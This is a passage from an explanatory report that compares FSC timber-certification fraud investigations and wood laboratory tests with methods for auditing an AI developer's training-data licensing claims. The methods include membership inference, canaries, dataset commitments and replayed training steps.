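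One such investigation began in March 2021 and covered wood pellets from Asia, which power stations burn in place of coal. After receiving allegations about the trade, ASI collected records from 136 certificate holders. An Viet Phat Energy, a large Vietnamese producer, had documents recording purchases of certified raw material in 2020. FSC reported that ASI visited some of the suppliers named in the documents and found that nobody had harvested the certified forests and that the suppliers had sold the company no certified wood. An audit of An Viet Phat's books alone could easily have missed this, because the false purchases made the books balance. FSC expelled the company for three and a half years but readmitted it after 14 months, according to Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025).

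ASI then looked at the whole chain from Vietnam's certified forests to its pellet factories. It gathered data for 2022 from 56 holders of forest certificates and 368 processors and traders, covering more than 241,600 hectares. FSC's *Final results of the Vietnam Forest Management investigation* (2025) describes volume mismatches and other warning signs that led ASI to examine ten groups of connected companies more closely. ASI recommended that FSC expel three companies, and FSC was considering expelling a fourth, which had deliberately obstructed the inquiry. Certifiers cancelled six certificates because the holders never sent their data. A few other companies gave up their certificates voluntarily, in some cases possibly to avoid scrutiny.

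The inquiry also found a weakness in the records. Many small forest owners share one certificate through a group. Some groups let their members sell directly to buyers, who then prepared the invoice and other documents. The group that held the certificate did not know about the sale. Comparing the buyer's and seller's records is useful only if each party kept its own, because records written by the buyer alone will match whether or not they are true.

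A third investigation, into birch plywood, began in 2023. ASI wanted to know whether uncertified birch, including Russian timber that FSC had banned after the invasion of Ukraine, was entering certified supply chains through countries such as Latvia, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and China. It carried out 12 inspections in five countries, some of them without warning. By October 2025 FSC had expelled four companies, according to FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025):

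- Petek, in Türkiye, told its certifier that it had sold no FSC products from 2021 to 2023. Three other certificate holders reported buying certified plywood from it.
- Xuzhou Aoxin, in China, also denied making any certified sales, but a trading partner confirmed that it had.
- Furuida had close business ties with Xuzhou Aoxin, and the two companies' certificates covered almost the same products.
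- Tianma Lvjian sold wood as certified to two companies without having enough certified stock, and did not report the sales.

A company that reports no certified sales gives its auditor very little to check. But its customers have good reason to report their purchases, which they need to cover their own certified sales. Comparing the two sets of reports can therefore reveal sales the company hid, unless it persuades its customers to hide the purchases too. Since January 2026, FSC has let the public see which companies have reported no sales.

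ASI could not always trace the birch back to the forest. Some companies refused to cooperate or lacked documents, and others had lost their certificates before the investigation ended. Several still held Russian birch from before the war. Old stock complicates any reconciliation, because a company can explain a surplus by saying the material was already in its warehouse. An auditor therefore needs reliable stock figures for both the start and the end of the period.

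The method is also slow. FSC published the Vietnamese results in August 2025, more than two and a half years after the last transaction, and customers had presumably burned most of the pellets by then. Peter Feilberg, head of Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies companies under FSC's rules, told Mongabay that tracking down paper records can take one to two years. He also said the approach covers "a very, very tiny share" of the wood in the system.

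### How much certified wood is falsely labelled

In October 2025 Guillery publicly estimated that 20–30% of the claims in FSC's system had been false during his time there, and said he had seen nothing to suggest that the figure had since fallen. For example, he said that nearly every snowboard in Europe and the United States had an FSC label for several years, and that almost all of those labels turned out to be false. A senior FSC official, who spoke to Mongabay anonymously, thought the true share was probably higher than 30%.

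FSC (2025) rejected the estimate as outdated and unsupported by evidence. It said it had discovered the snowboard problem itself, in the supply of paulownia, a light wood, and had expelled several companies. Since 2021 it has required companies to trace paulownia back to the certified forest before selling it with an FSC claim. When ASI rechecked the supply chain in 2022, it found only one company making false claims.

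The environmental group Earthsight has estimated the value of FSC fraud at $10–30 billion a year, a figure Mongabay could not verify. Three of Earthsight's examples were worth about $250 million together. Even if all three had happened in a single year, they would make up only 2.5% of the lower estimate, so most of the total must come from assumptions about undetected fraud.

Earthsight also points out that the area of certified forest has fallen by 30% since 2022, when Russia and Belarus left the system, while the number of companies licensed to trade certified wood has risen by 37% (Forest Machine Magazine's *Fraud threatens collapse of world’s biggest wood sustainability watchdog*). FSC attributes the growth to demand. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because it compares forest area with the number of companies, and a company can hold a chain-of-custody certificate without handling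 any certified wood. In 2022, FSC's members voted down a proposal to change this. A much better test would compare the volume of certified wood leaving the forests with the volume reaching the shops, but FSC does not collect the necessary figures.

Transaction verification cannot settle the question either. In Vietnam, FSC expelled or considered expelling four of 424 companies, or about 1%. But one large company can account for a great deal of wood, and ASI tends to investigate products that already look suspicious, so its results do not represent the whole system. Guillery's estimate has a similar problem, since he spent ten years looking into suspected fraud. He knew the system better than almost anyone outside FSC, so his figure should be taken seriously, but as an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. FSC could measure the share of false claims by picking a few hundred claims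 at random and tracing each one back to a forest.

### Volume tracking and Motion 30

An alternative to occasional investigations is for every company to report its certified purchases and sales to a central system, which would compare them automatically. In the sawmill example, the system would flag the surplus as soon as factories B and C entered their purchases.

Guillery's team built such a system, the Online Claims Platform, but companies objected to sharing their data. FSC never made it compulsory and retired it in 2019.

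The British home-improvement retailer Kingfisher tried again in 2022, proposing compulsory traceability to FSC's members in Motion 30. A motion needs the support of each of FSC's three chambers, so the economic chamber, which represents companies, can block one that the environmental and social chambers favour. The economic chamber stopped Motion 30, though accounts differ on how. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that 74% of the total vote was in favour but that the economic chamber voted against by 54% to 46%. In Holst (2025), *Be brave, be part of the solution*, Ewan Brown of Kingfisher recalls that the chamber fell a few votes short of a quorum.

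Brown says the objections concerned cost, data security and companies without the necessary technology. These worries are reasonable, because a central record of who buys what from whom would be valuable to competitors, and a small sawmill would have to enter every sale. Brown replies that smallholders can now upload data from a phone, that companies can buy suitable ready-made software, and that the cotton industry already uses similar systems. He also thinks even a 5% rate of false claims would be too high.

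For the next general assembly, Kingfisher split the proposal into two stages, a study followed by an implementation plan. Members passed this version, again numbered Motion 30, in Panama in October 2025 (FSC, 2025).

On its help page for FSC Trace, its new digital record of sales, FSC describes the motion as a roadmap towards "potential" universal adoption by 2030, with members deciding later whether to make the system compulsory. Mongabay, which saw the proposal shortly before the vote, reported that members would decide at the next assembly in 2028, so the economic chamber could still block universal use by 2030. In November 2025, a news digest quoted text it attributed to FSC that called for every certificate holder to use the system by 2030 at the latest. That text probably came from an earlier version of the motion, since Mongabay reported that earlier versions had not required a second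 vote.

The work was at an early stage in mid-2026. FSC's annual report, published in June, describes the motion as a commitment to "evaluate the potential adoption" of volume tracking and to prepare a process for further discussion. FSC has promised to make FSC Trace compulsory in certain high-risk supply chains, but elsewhere it is voluntary, and a company can enter only some of its products. This limits its use for reconciliation, since a dishonest company would leave out the sales that don't balance.

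### Reconciling Northmere's licensed tokens

Northmere says that its model processed 4 trillion licensed tokens. An auditor can test this figure much as an inspector tests a feed mill's books, by working out how many licensed tokens the model could have processed:

licensed tokens processed = tokens bought × share that survived filtering × average number of uses

Suppose the contracts and delivery records show that Northmere bought 2.5 trillion tokens of text. It kept 70% of this, or 1.75 trillion, after filtering and removing duplicates, and trained the model on each remaining token twice. That accounts for 3.5 trillion of the 4 trillion tokens Northmere claimed, leaving 500 billion with no source.

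Small errors in the inputs could account for a gap of this size. If 80% of the text had survived filtering, the result would be exactly 4 trillion. An average of 2.3 uses would also close the gap. The auditor therefore has to take both figures from records that Northmere's software made during processing and training. If she accepted estimates from Northmere's staff, the staff could adjust one to close the gap.

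Breaking the total down by supplier shows where to look. Suppose Northmere bought text from three suppliers (all figures in trillions of tokens):

| Supplier | Bought | Survived filtering | Expected after two uses | Recorded as licensed in the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book publisher | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| News archive | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.76 |
| Discussion forum | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
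| Total | 2.50 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

The whole gap is in the news archive. Each token is used twice, so the 1.76 trillion tokens in the last column must come from 880 billion distinct tokens, but only 630 billion came through from the archive. The other 250 billion must have received the label some other way.

There could be an innocent explanation. When Northmere's software removed duplicates, it may have kept crawled copies of the archive's articles instead of the licensed ones. If staff later noticed that the contract covered these articles, they might have marked the crawled copies as licensed. The auditor could check this by comparing the 250 billion tokens with the archive as the supplier delivered it. If the tokens matched, the claim that Northmere held a contract for every document could still be true, but if they came from other newspapers' articles, it would be false.

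To do all this, the auditor needs several records from each data vendor:

- the contract, with its dates, its permission to train AI models and any limit on the number of models or uses
- a list of the files delivered, with the size and digital fingerprint of each
- invoices and proof of payment
- a record of later deliveries, replacements and requests to delete material
- if the vendor resells other people's work, its own contracts with the owners

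She should ask the vendors for these directly. An Viet Phat's purchase documents looked fine until ASI visited the suppliers, and Petek's denials failed because its customers had kept their own records. Data brokers deserve particular attention because a scheme that covered developers and publishers but not the companies between them would repeat the mistake that the American organic rule had to correct.

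Contracts that charge by use have the same weakness as the Vietnamese invoices. If Northmere pays 10 euros for every million tokens processed, only Northmere knows how many tokens that was, so it has to give the vendor the number to bill. The vendor's invoice then repeats Northmere's own figure and can't confirm it. Charging by use does make exaggeration expensive, though, which a flat fee does not. Northmere would owe 40 million euros on the 4 trillion tokens it claims and only 35 million on the 3.5 trillion it can explain. An auditor who found that it had paid 35 million would know that it had given the public one figure and its suppliers another.

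The scheme would also have to choose a unit, because publishers sell articles and books, and two developers may split the same article into different numbers of tokens. Vendors and developers could compare documents and characters, and convert to tokens only at the end. A computer can count delivered files exactly, so the scheme wouldn't need to allow any difference between the vendor's and developer's counts at delivery. FSC Trace accepts a sale if the buyer's and seller's quantities are within 5% of each other, which is sensible for wood. For Northmere's purchases, 5% would be 125 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 900,000 novels.

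### Why free copying weakens the check

Comparing totals across companies reveals little because a vendor can sell the same archive many times. Ten buyers of the 900-billion-token news archive could honestly report 9 trillion licensed tokens between them. If a regulator added up every developer's claims and found that they exceeded the text publishers own, the surplus would not prove that any claim was false. A suspiciously large market share could not expose a developer either, whereas Constant's 7% of the corn crop might have exposed him.

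Within one company, training on the same data more than once inflates the total in a similar way, so a scheme should require developers to report distinct tokens as well as tokens processed. Repetition doesn't increase the number of distinct tokens, so that number cannot exceed the amount bought.

Copying also makes substitution cheap. Suppose Northmere bought 2.5 trillion tokens of old forum posts for very little money, deleted them, and gave the "licensed" label to the same quantity of pirated books. Every total would still balance. A chocolate factory could make a similar swap by using ordinary beans in its labelled bars, but it would have to buy certified beans for every batch, while Northmere would only have to buy the posts once.

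The best defence is to reconcile documents as well as quantities. The auditor would look up each document that Northmere recorded as licensed, or a random sample of them, in the vendors' delivery lists. The pirated books would fail this check because no vendor had delivered them. Filtering changes documents, and even a tiny change produces a different fingerprint, so Northmere would need to keep a record linking each cleaned document to its original file. The auditor could then check that original against the vendor's copy.

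Contracts that limit the number of uses would also restore some scarcity, because the auditor could compare the uses bought with the uses made. Many licences may not set such limits, and publishers would have to negotiate for them.

Documents and deliveries can match perfectly even when a claim is false. The grain from Constant's sprayed fields came from certified land in believable quantities, so comparing records would not have singled it out. Comparing records also would not reveal that a newspaper had licensed freelancers' photographs without owning the rights, and the auditor would have to ask the photographers to find out.

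## Testing the finished product

A laboratory test can show that a table labelled oak is made of beech, even if all the invoices match. Forestry and food schemes use such tests to supplement audits, and researchers have developed rough equivalents for AI models.

### What laboratory tests can show

| Test | What the laboratory examines | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood anatomy | Cell structure, under a lens or microscope | The genus, such as oak | Rarely identifies the exact species or where the tree grew |
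| DNA | Genetic sequences | The species, and sometimes the region | Processing can destroy the DNA |
| Stable isotopes | Ratios of heavier to lighter forms of elements such as hydrogen and oxygen | Whether the wood could have come from the stated place | Weak between neighbouring places |
| Trace elements | Small amounts of elements the tree took up from the soil | The same | Needs many reference samples |
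| Pesticide residues | Traces of the chemicals on the laboratory's list | Whether the food contains them | Misses sprays that have broken down |

DNA barcoding identifies a tree's species from short standard stretches of DNA, while DNA fingerprinting compares the tree's genetic variation with that of trees from known places. When the Thünen Institute, a German research body, arranged a blind test on African timber, it used anatomy and barcoding to identify the species, and fingerprinting and isotopes to determine the origin.

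Isotope tests work because trees take up water from rain, and the ratios of hydrogen and oxygen isotopes in rain vary with latitude and distance from the sea. The laboratory compares the wood with reference samples from known locations.

### Mislabelled wood in American shops

For *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products*, Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues (2019) bought 73 products, including furniture, kitchen tools and musical instruments, from 29 large American retailers. Wood anatomists examined 183 specimens from these products, at first without knowing what the labels claimed. Of the 73 products, 45 (62%) were misdescribed. Forty contained the wrong wood and 15 were the wrong type of product, such as a veneer over fibreboard sold as solid wood. Ten had both faults.

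The researchers chose products sold as containing high-risk woods, so the 62% does not apply to American wood products in general. They thought honest mistakes could explain about a fifth of the incorrect species claims. The study did not measure how reliable certified products are.

They then sent 55 known specimens to outside laboratories to check the laboratories' accuracy. Five laboratories returned results, correctly identifying between 6% and 76% of the full set. The one with the lowest score had attempted only ten specimens. The other four averaged 81% on the American woods they attempted but 52% on foreign ones, which made up most of the wood in the shop products. A buyer who relies on a wood test should therefore ask how well that laboratory identifies known samples of similar wood.

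Few laboratories do this work. Those that answered a survey identified about 830 specimens a year in total, typically for $50 to $200 each. By comparison, the United States imported more than 93 million pieces of wooden furniture in 2017.

### The bamboo toilet paper case

In November 2023 the British consumer group Which? had an independent laboratory test toilet paper from five brands that claimed to use only bamboo. The laboratory used TAPPI T 401, a standard industry test that separates paper into its fibres and identifies them. Two brands, Who Gives a Crap and The Cheeky Panda, passed. Bazoo's sample was 26% bamboo. Naked Sprout's was only 4% unidentified grass fibre, and Bumboo's only 3%. The rest was mostly hardwood such as eucalyptus.

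After Which? published the results in March 2024, ASI traced the three brands' supply chains and compared the transaction records of 14 certificate holders, according to FSC's *Investigation into bamboo toilet paper* (2024). Bazoo and Bumboo had both bought from a Chinese company, Join Bums, which had sold large volumes with FSC 100% claims while telling its certifier that it had sold nothing certified. FSC concluded that the false claims were deliberate and expelled the company for eight years.

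Naked Sprout, now called Naked Paper, had a different supplier and disputed the result. *Our response to the recent Which? article* (Naked Paper, 2025) describes sending sheets from a single roll to four laboratories. One reported 62.6% bamboo and another 49%. The other two could not give a percentage, because unbleached bamboo fibres look too much like hardwood. A French paper research centre could not measure the mix either. The company adds that FSC found no evidence of false claims in its supply chain. TAPPI, the association behind the test, had told Which? that it saw no problem with how the test was applied.

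This is Naked Paper's own account, and both percentages for the roll were well below 100%. But if laboratories disagree this much about one roll, a single result is weak evidence against that brand. The case against Join Bums is much stronger because the records supported the laboratory's findings. Even a test with an uncertain error rate can be very useful for deciding whose records to check.

### Birch from the wrong country

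After Russia invaded Ukraine, timber companies had a reason to disguise Russian birch as wood from elsewhere. Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, used 929 reference samples from Eastern Europe to build a test for false claims of origin. The test estimates the isotope ratios and trace elements expected in wood from each location, and rejects a claim only if the sample matches no location in the claimed area.

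When claims named a whole country, the test rejected about 40% of simulated false claims and wrongly rejected about 5% of true ones. It caught 60% of false claims when they named an area a quarter of a degree across. It did worst when the true and claimed countries were neighbours or at similar latitudes. A second method, which estimates where a sample came from, was off by 180 to 230 kilometres on average. FSC is far more optimistic, stating on its *Wood ID* page that isotope and genetic tests together can locate wood "within a few kilometres".

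In April 2025 World Forest ID, a wood-testing organisation that FSC helped to launch, published a study of birch sold in Britain. Of the 52 certified samples, most were certified by FSC and the rest by a rival scheme, PEFC; 46% of the 52 came from somewhere other than their stated origin. Earthsight calculated that between 36% and 55% of the FSC samples must have had false origins, depending on how the errors were divided between the schemes. Timber Industry News' *Up to 50 percent of imported European timber* (2025) reports that, across the study, 50% of samples labelled as Polish failed, as did 33% of Ukrainian, 30% of Estonian and 27% of Latvian ones.

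False positives probably don't explain this. At a rate of 5%, 52 honestly labelled samples would produce two or three false positives, but the study flagged about 24. The sample is small, though, and birch from countries bordering Russia and Belarus is an especially risky product, so the result cannot be extended to FSC wood in general.

FSC (2025) called the evidence "troubling" but said it could not identify the companies because the study had anonymised them. It was already examining the 2023 records of 665 companies that traded birch panels. FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation* reports no evidence that certificate holders bought from Russian companies after April 2022, though some still had Russian wood bought earlier. Old stock might explain how Russian birch reached Britain, but not why its label named another country. FSC also found that some companies had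 falsified documents and that others had given up their certificates after the inquiry began, so the records are weak evidence against the laboratory results. FSC has since expelled four more companies over birch plywood, bringing the total to eight.

Mongabay reports that these tests cannot detect uncertified wood of the same species from the same country. This is their most important limit, and better laboratories would not remove it, because two birches on either side of a certified forest's boundary have the same cell structure and grew in the same rain. Only records or an inspection can show which one the owner was entitled to sell as certified.

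### Membership inference

A model tends to predict text it was trained on better than similar text it was not trained on. Membership inference uses this difference. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on a document, called the loss, and flags the document as likely training data if the loss is below a threshold.

Some text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. A better test compares the model's loss on a document with the losses of other models, some trained with the document and some without it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of this kind that was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low false-positive rates. But training comparison models as large as Northmere's would cost too much.

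Tests for whether a document was used to train a large language model still perform poorly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) evaluated them on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, so the researchers knew the right answers. They matched used and unused documents closely and removed any "unused" document that also appeared in the training data. The best test had an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen used document above a randomly chosen unused one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Specially selected mathematics data was the easiest to detect. The main patterns also held for other models.

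The size of the training set is part of the problem. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the accuracy of membership inference falls towards random guessing as the training set grows. Northmere's model processed 20 trillion tokens, and one article among them leaves very little trace.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a publisher owns 100 magazines and tests 1,000 articles from each on Northmere's model. Northmere trained on 1,000 of these 100,000 articles. The test catches 30% of used articles and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones:

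| | Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1,000 | 300 |
| Not used | 99,000 | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,290 |

Only 300 of the 1,290 flagged articles were used, so 77% of the accusations would be false. The share is this high because the 1% error rate applies to 99 times as many articles as the 30% success rate does. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) made the same point about image models and noted that researchers often left false-alarm rates out of their results.

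The example also makes favorable assumptions about the test. If the scores of used and unused documents followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.68 would detect only about 5% of used documents at a 1% false-positive rate. It would correctly flag about 50 articles and wrongly flag 990.

### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

The publisher also has to show that the false-positive rate is 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a publisher cannot show this for ordinary documents. The relevant rate is the probability that a model trained in the same way, but without the article, would still fail the test. Measuring it would require retraining Northmere's model many times without the article, and the publisher has neither the data nor the money to do that.

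Researchers have tried three shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each:

- **Testing newer documents.** Articles published after the model's training ended were certainly not used. But they mention new people and events, so they may surprise the model for that reason alone.
- **Matching the two groups.** Researchers can select used and unused documents that look alike. This reduces the bias, but the resulting test detects little and applies to few documents.
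- **Testing unpublished drafts.** A draft resembles the published article closely. But other people quote and summarise the published version, and the model may have trained on their text even if it never processed the article.

Tests also frequently flag unused items that closely resemble used ones, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. If Northmere trained on one newspaper's report of a football match, a test might well flag a rival's report of the same match. Northmere could demonstrate such errors in court to discredit the whole test.

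Membership inference still has some use. The publisher could reasonably ask an auditor to look into an article with a very suspicious score. But an auditor who has the training data can search it directly for all 100,000 articles, so the test is mainly useful to people without access to the data, or for deciding whether to demand access.

### Pooling documents

Dataset inference combines the results for many documents to check whether a developer used a whole collection. Suppose the 1,000 articles Northmere used all came from one magazine. The test would flag about 300 articles from that magazine and about 10 from each of the other 99. If the publisher set a cut-off of 30 flags per magazine, an unused magazine would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, assuming that errors on different articles are independent. The weaker test, which catches only 5% of used articles, would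 flag about 50 of the used magazine's articles, still above the cut-off.

Pooling helps much less if the used articles are scattered, with ten in each magazine. The test would then flag about 13 articles per magazine instead of 10, and no single magazine would stand out. The total would be 1,290 flags, compared with 1,000 if Northmere had used nothing. But if the true false-positive rate were 1.3%, the publisher would get 1,300 flags from a model that had never trained on its work.

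The calculation still depends on the false-positive rate, and one rate may not suit every magazine. If a magazine publishes formulaic recipes and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, that magazine will collect 50 flags even if Northmere never used it. To avoid this, a tester normally compares the suspect collection with similar documents that the developer cannot have used. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that owners seldom keep such documents in reserve. It also reports measurable differences between training posts and randomly reserved posts from a single author's blog, and such differences can lead to false accusations. The paper proposes generating the comparison documents with a model, which would remove the need for a reserve, but the generated text would have to resemble the author's very closely to avoid the same problem.

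Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities these tests need, so two methods use the model's written answers instead. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* compares the suspect model with two sets of reference models, one trained on the disputed data and one not, and checks which set it resembles more. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the suspect model extra training on part of the collection, then compares its answers on the rest before and after. The answers change more if the model had already been trained on the collection. The researchers report that the method detects most datasets that were used in training, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

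A false-positive rate of 5% may be acceptable when a publisher has good reason to suspect that Northmere used a particular archive, but it is too high for screening. If the publisher tested all 100 magazines this way and Northmere had used one, it could expect about five false accusations alongside the true one. With pooling, the base-rate problem applies to collections instead of articles, and it remains serious unless the false-positive rate is very low.

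### Markers planted in advance

A document's owner can make the test's false-positive rate known by adding a random marker, called a canary, before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A tester then compares the probability the model assigns to the article's number with the probabilities it assigns to other numbers the site could have drawn. If the model never processed the article, the true number is no more likely to rank highly than any other, so its chance of ranking among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*, whatever else the model trained on.

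Suppose the publisher had done this for all 100,000 articles. For each one, the tester would compare the true number with 9,999 others chosen at random and flag the article only if the true number came first. The false-positive rate would be 1 in 10,000, so the 99,000 unused articles would produce about ten false alarms. If the test still caught 30% of the used articles, it would flag about 310 articles in total, and 97% of the flags would be right, compared with 23% before.

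In practice the test might catch far fewer, because a model may not learn a number it processed only once. The publisher could make the number easier to learn by repeating it in every article in a magazine, but a positive result would then show only that Northmere had used something from that magazine.

Canaries have other practical limits. They cannot protect articles that developers have already copied, and Northmere's cleaning software might remove the planted digits. The tester needs the model's probabilities, which may require Northmere's cooperation. The publisher must also prove that it chose the numbers at random beforehand, for instance by leaving a sealed list with a third party. Otherwise the publisher could search for a number to which the model already assigns a high probability and claim to have planted it.

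Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a different use for canaries, in which producers of particularly dangerous data plant unique identifiers in it so that others can detect whether a developer has used it without authorisation.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text, which makes it harder to remove. For example, software might use a secret random key to choose between "big" and "large" throughout an archive. A model trained on enough of this text would make the same choices slightly more often, and the owner could test whether its word choices matched the key more often than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues consider this statistically sound too, but some authors would object to software choosing their words.

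A marker shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer found it. If another site copied the article with its marker, Northmere could have trained on the copy without visiting the publisher's site. Whether this matters depends on what Northmere promised. Its rewritten exclusion claim covers close copies on any website, so a marker from a protected page would be strong evidence that the claim was false. If Northmere had promised only not to crawl the publisher's site, the same result would not show that it broke its promise.

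### Verbatim extraction

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept a long, distinctive match as proof that the model trained on the passage, because it would otherwise have a negligible chance of producing it. But Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages missing from their training data, so a tester should choose long passages that appear nowhere else and are not easily assembled from other texts. A famous speech from a novel would be a poor choice, since hundreds of websites may quote it.

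Extraction has the opposite weakness to ordinary membership inference. A positive result can be very convincing, but the test misses most of what a model trained on. Shen and colleagues note that even people who try to extract training data cannot recover every item.

### Why a negative result cannot prove a list complete

For all these tests, the tester has to choose which books or websites to look for, just as a residue laboratory finds only the pesticides on its list. If Northmere publishes a list of sources and a tester finds convincing evidence that the model was trained on a pirated library missing from it, the list is incomplete. But if she tests for fifty known pirate libraries and finds nothing, Northmere might still have used another one, or her tests might have missed one of the fifty. She also cannot sample passages at random from the training data, as an auditor with access to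 it could.

Reworded text is even harder to detect. If Northmere had another model retell the pirated books and trained only on the retellings, extraction would probably fail and most canaries would disappear, although some watermarks might leave a trace.

The tests also cannot establish consent. A licensed copy of a novel and a pirated one contain the same words, so training on either has the same effect on the model. As with the two birches at the forest boundary, the tester has to check the records.

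The tests can help an auditor decide whether to trust those records. Suppose Northmere gives her a folder it describes as the complete training data, and she searches it for a marked article but doesn't find it. If the canary test then shows that the model learned the article's number, the folder is almost certainly incomplete. She can demand the missing data even if she doesn't know how much is missing.

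## Signed and cryptographic records of a training run

A canary can show that a developer's folder of training data is incomplete but can't recover what is missing. An auditor would be much better off with a record that the training software writes as it runs and nobody can edit afterwards. FSC has built such a system for timber sales, and its main weakness also affects records of training data.

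### FSC Trace

FSC Trace records sales of certified wood on a blockchain, a ledger in which each block of entries includes a digital fingerprint of the block before it. If someone changed an old entry, the fingerprint of its block would no longer match the copy in the next block. Michael Marus, FSC's chief information officer, told Hall and Treiblmaier (2023) in an interview for *Forest Stewardship Council’s Blockchain* that not even a system administrator can change a record. Only the companies involved in a sale can see its details.

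To record a sale, one company enters it and the other confirms it. FSC (2026) requires the two companies to agree on their licence codes, the invoice date, the product category, the species and the quantity. If any of these differ, the claim stays "unmatched". A seller that hides a sale from its auditor therefore risks exposure when the buyer enters it. FSC tested an early version in Ukraine and China in 2021 and 2022. Companies could upload thousands of sales at once, but their trading partners sometimes took days or weeks to enter the matching data.

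When Marus announced the pilots, he noted that people could inflate volumes by tampering with paper documents or falsifying them. A blockchain prevents tampering well, but it does much less about documents that were false from the start. Suppose a trader sells 100 tonnes of uncertified birch as certified, and the buyer knows. Both companies enter the same figures, the software matches them, and the blockchain stores the false record. The same thing happens if the buyer has been fooled.

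Tara Ganesh of Earthsight describes undercover work in which wood launderers freely offered FSC certificates for Russian birch plywood (Holst, in *Without traceability, FSC risks becoming irrelevant*). FSC Trace has a field for where and when the trees were harvested, which an investigator could check. But the field is optional, and only forest owners and companies that bring new material into the system can fill it in.

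Other critics are more concerned about sales that never enter the system. Holst reported in 2025 that FSC Trace would not provide full volume control, while FSC maintained that it could. Both could be right, because the software can only add up the sales that companies enter. FSC has since opened the platform to all certificate holders, but its use is still voluntary. An anonymous FSC official quoted in Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) criticised the plan to make it compulsory only in high-risk supply chains, saying "they're all high risk". FSC's members are considering a universal system in which the customer would confirm each sale with what Robinson (2025), in *2025 FSC General Assembly in Panama*, calls a "digital handshake". Even that system could not expose a false claim that both parties supported.

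A permanent false entry is still of some use to an investigator because it shows who claimed what and when. A company that has confirmed a sale can't later replace the entry with one that better fits the evidence.

### Committing to a dataset

A developer can similarly commit to the exact contents of a dataset by publishing a fingerprint of it. A hash function produces this short fingerprint from a file of any size. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and for a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same one.

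Suppose Northmere's training data contains 20 billion documents. Its software computes a fingerprint for each document, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new one for each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. Northmere can publish the root, which is a few dozen characters long, and keep the documents secret.

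If an auditor later asks about a particular article, Northmere gives her the article and the 35 or so other fingerprints she needs to compute the root. If her result matches the published root, the article was in the committed dataset. She doesn't need to see the other documents.

It is harder to show that an article is absent from the training data than that it is present. The auditor has to check that the data produces the published root, then normally has to search all of it. A matching root shows that Northmere has not removed anything since it published the root, so Northmere should publish it before training begins. If it waited until a publisher complained, it could delete the disputed articles first and commit to the remaining data.

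Even an early commitment does not show what Northmere did with the dataset. Northmere could commit to a collection of licensed books and train on pirated ones.

### Signed steps and random replays

To connect the dataset to the model, the developer needs a record of every training step, meaning each batch of text and the adjustment to the weights that follows it. Suppose Northmere's run had a million steps of 20 million tokens each. For every step, its software would record:

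- a fingerprint of the weights before the step
- a fingerprint of the batch
- a fingerprint of the weights after the step
- a fingerprint of the previous record

The software then signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, Northmere can't later remove or reorder steps without being detected. The weights at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next.

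The chain could still be false from the start, like the birch sale. Northmere might process a batch of pirated books and record the fingerprint of a licensed batch. A replay check can catch this. The checker picks a step at random, loads the weights from before it, processes the recorded batch again and compares the result with the recorded weights. If Northmere had used another batch, the weights would differ. The checker has to choose the step after Northmere has fixed the record, since otherwise Northmere could record the true batch only for the steps it expected the checker to replay.

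Replaying every step would cost as much as the original training run, so the checker replays a sample. With a 1% sample, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps is 1 − 0.99^*k*:

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A pirated library of 50 billion tokens would fill 2,500 of Northmere's steps, so the check would almost certainly detect it. But a novel of 100,000 words would fit in one step, and the check would miss it 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the checker would have to replay 95% of the run.

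Replays also require the computers to reproduce their results exactly, which they normally don't. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that varies from one run to the next, and rounding produces tiny differences. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that forcing the chips to be consistent adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips.

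### From proof of training data to Training Witnesses

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a verifier a transcript of training, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier can replay parts of the run. It can also test the saved weights on the data, because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If Northmere claimed to have used a news archive in the third week, the weights it saved that week should predict those articles especially well.

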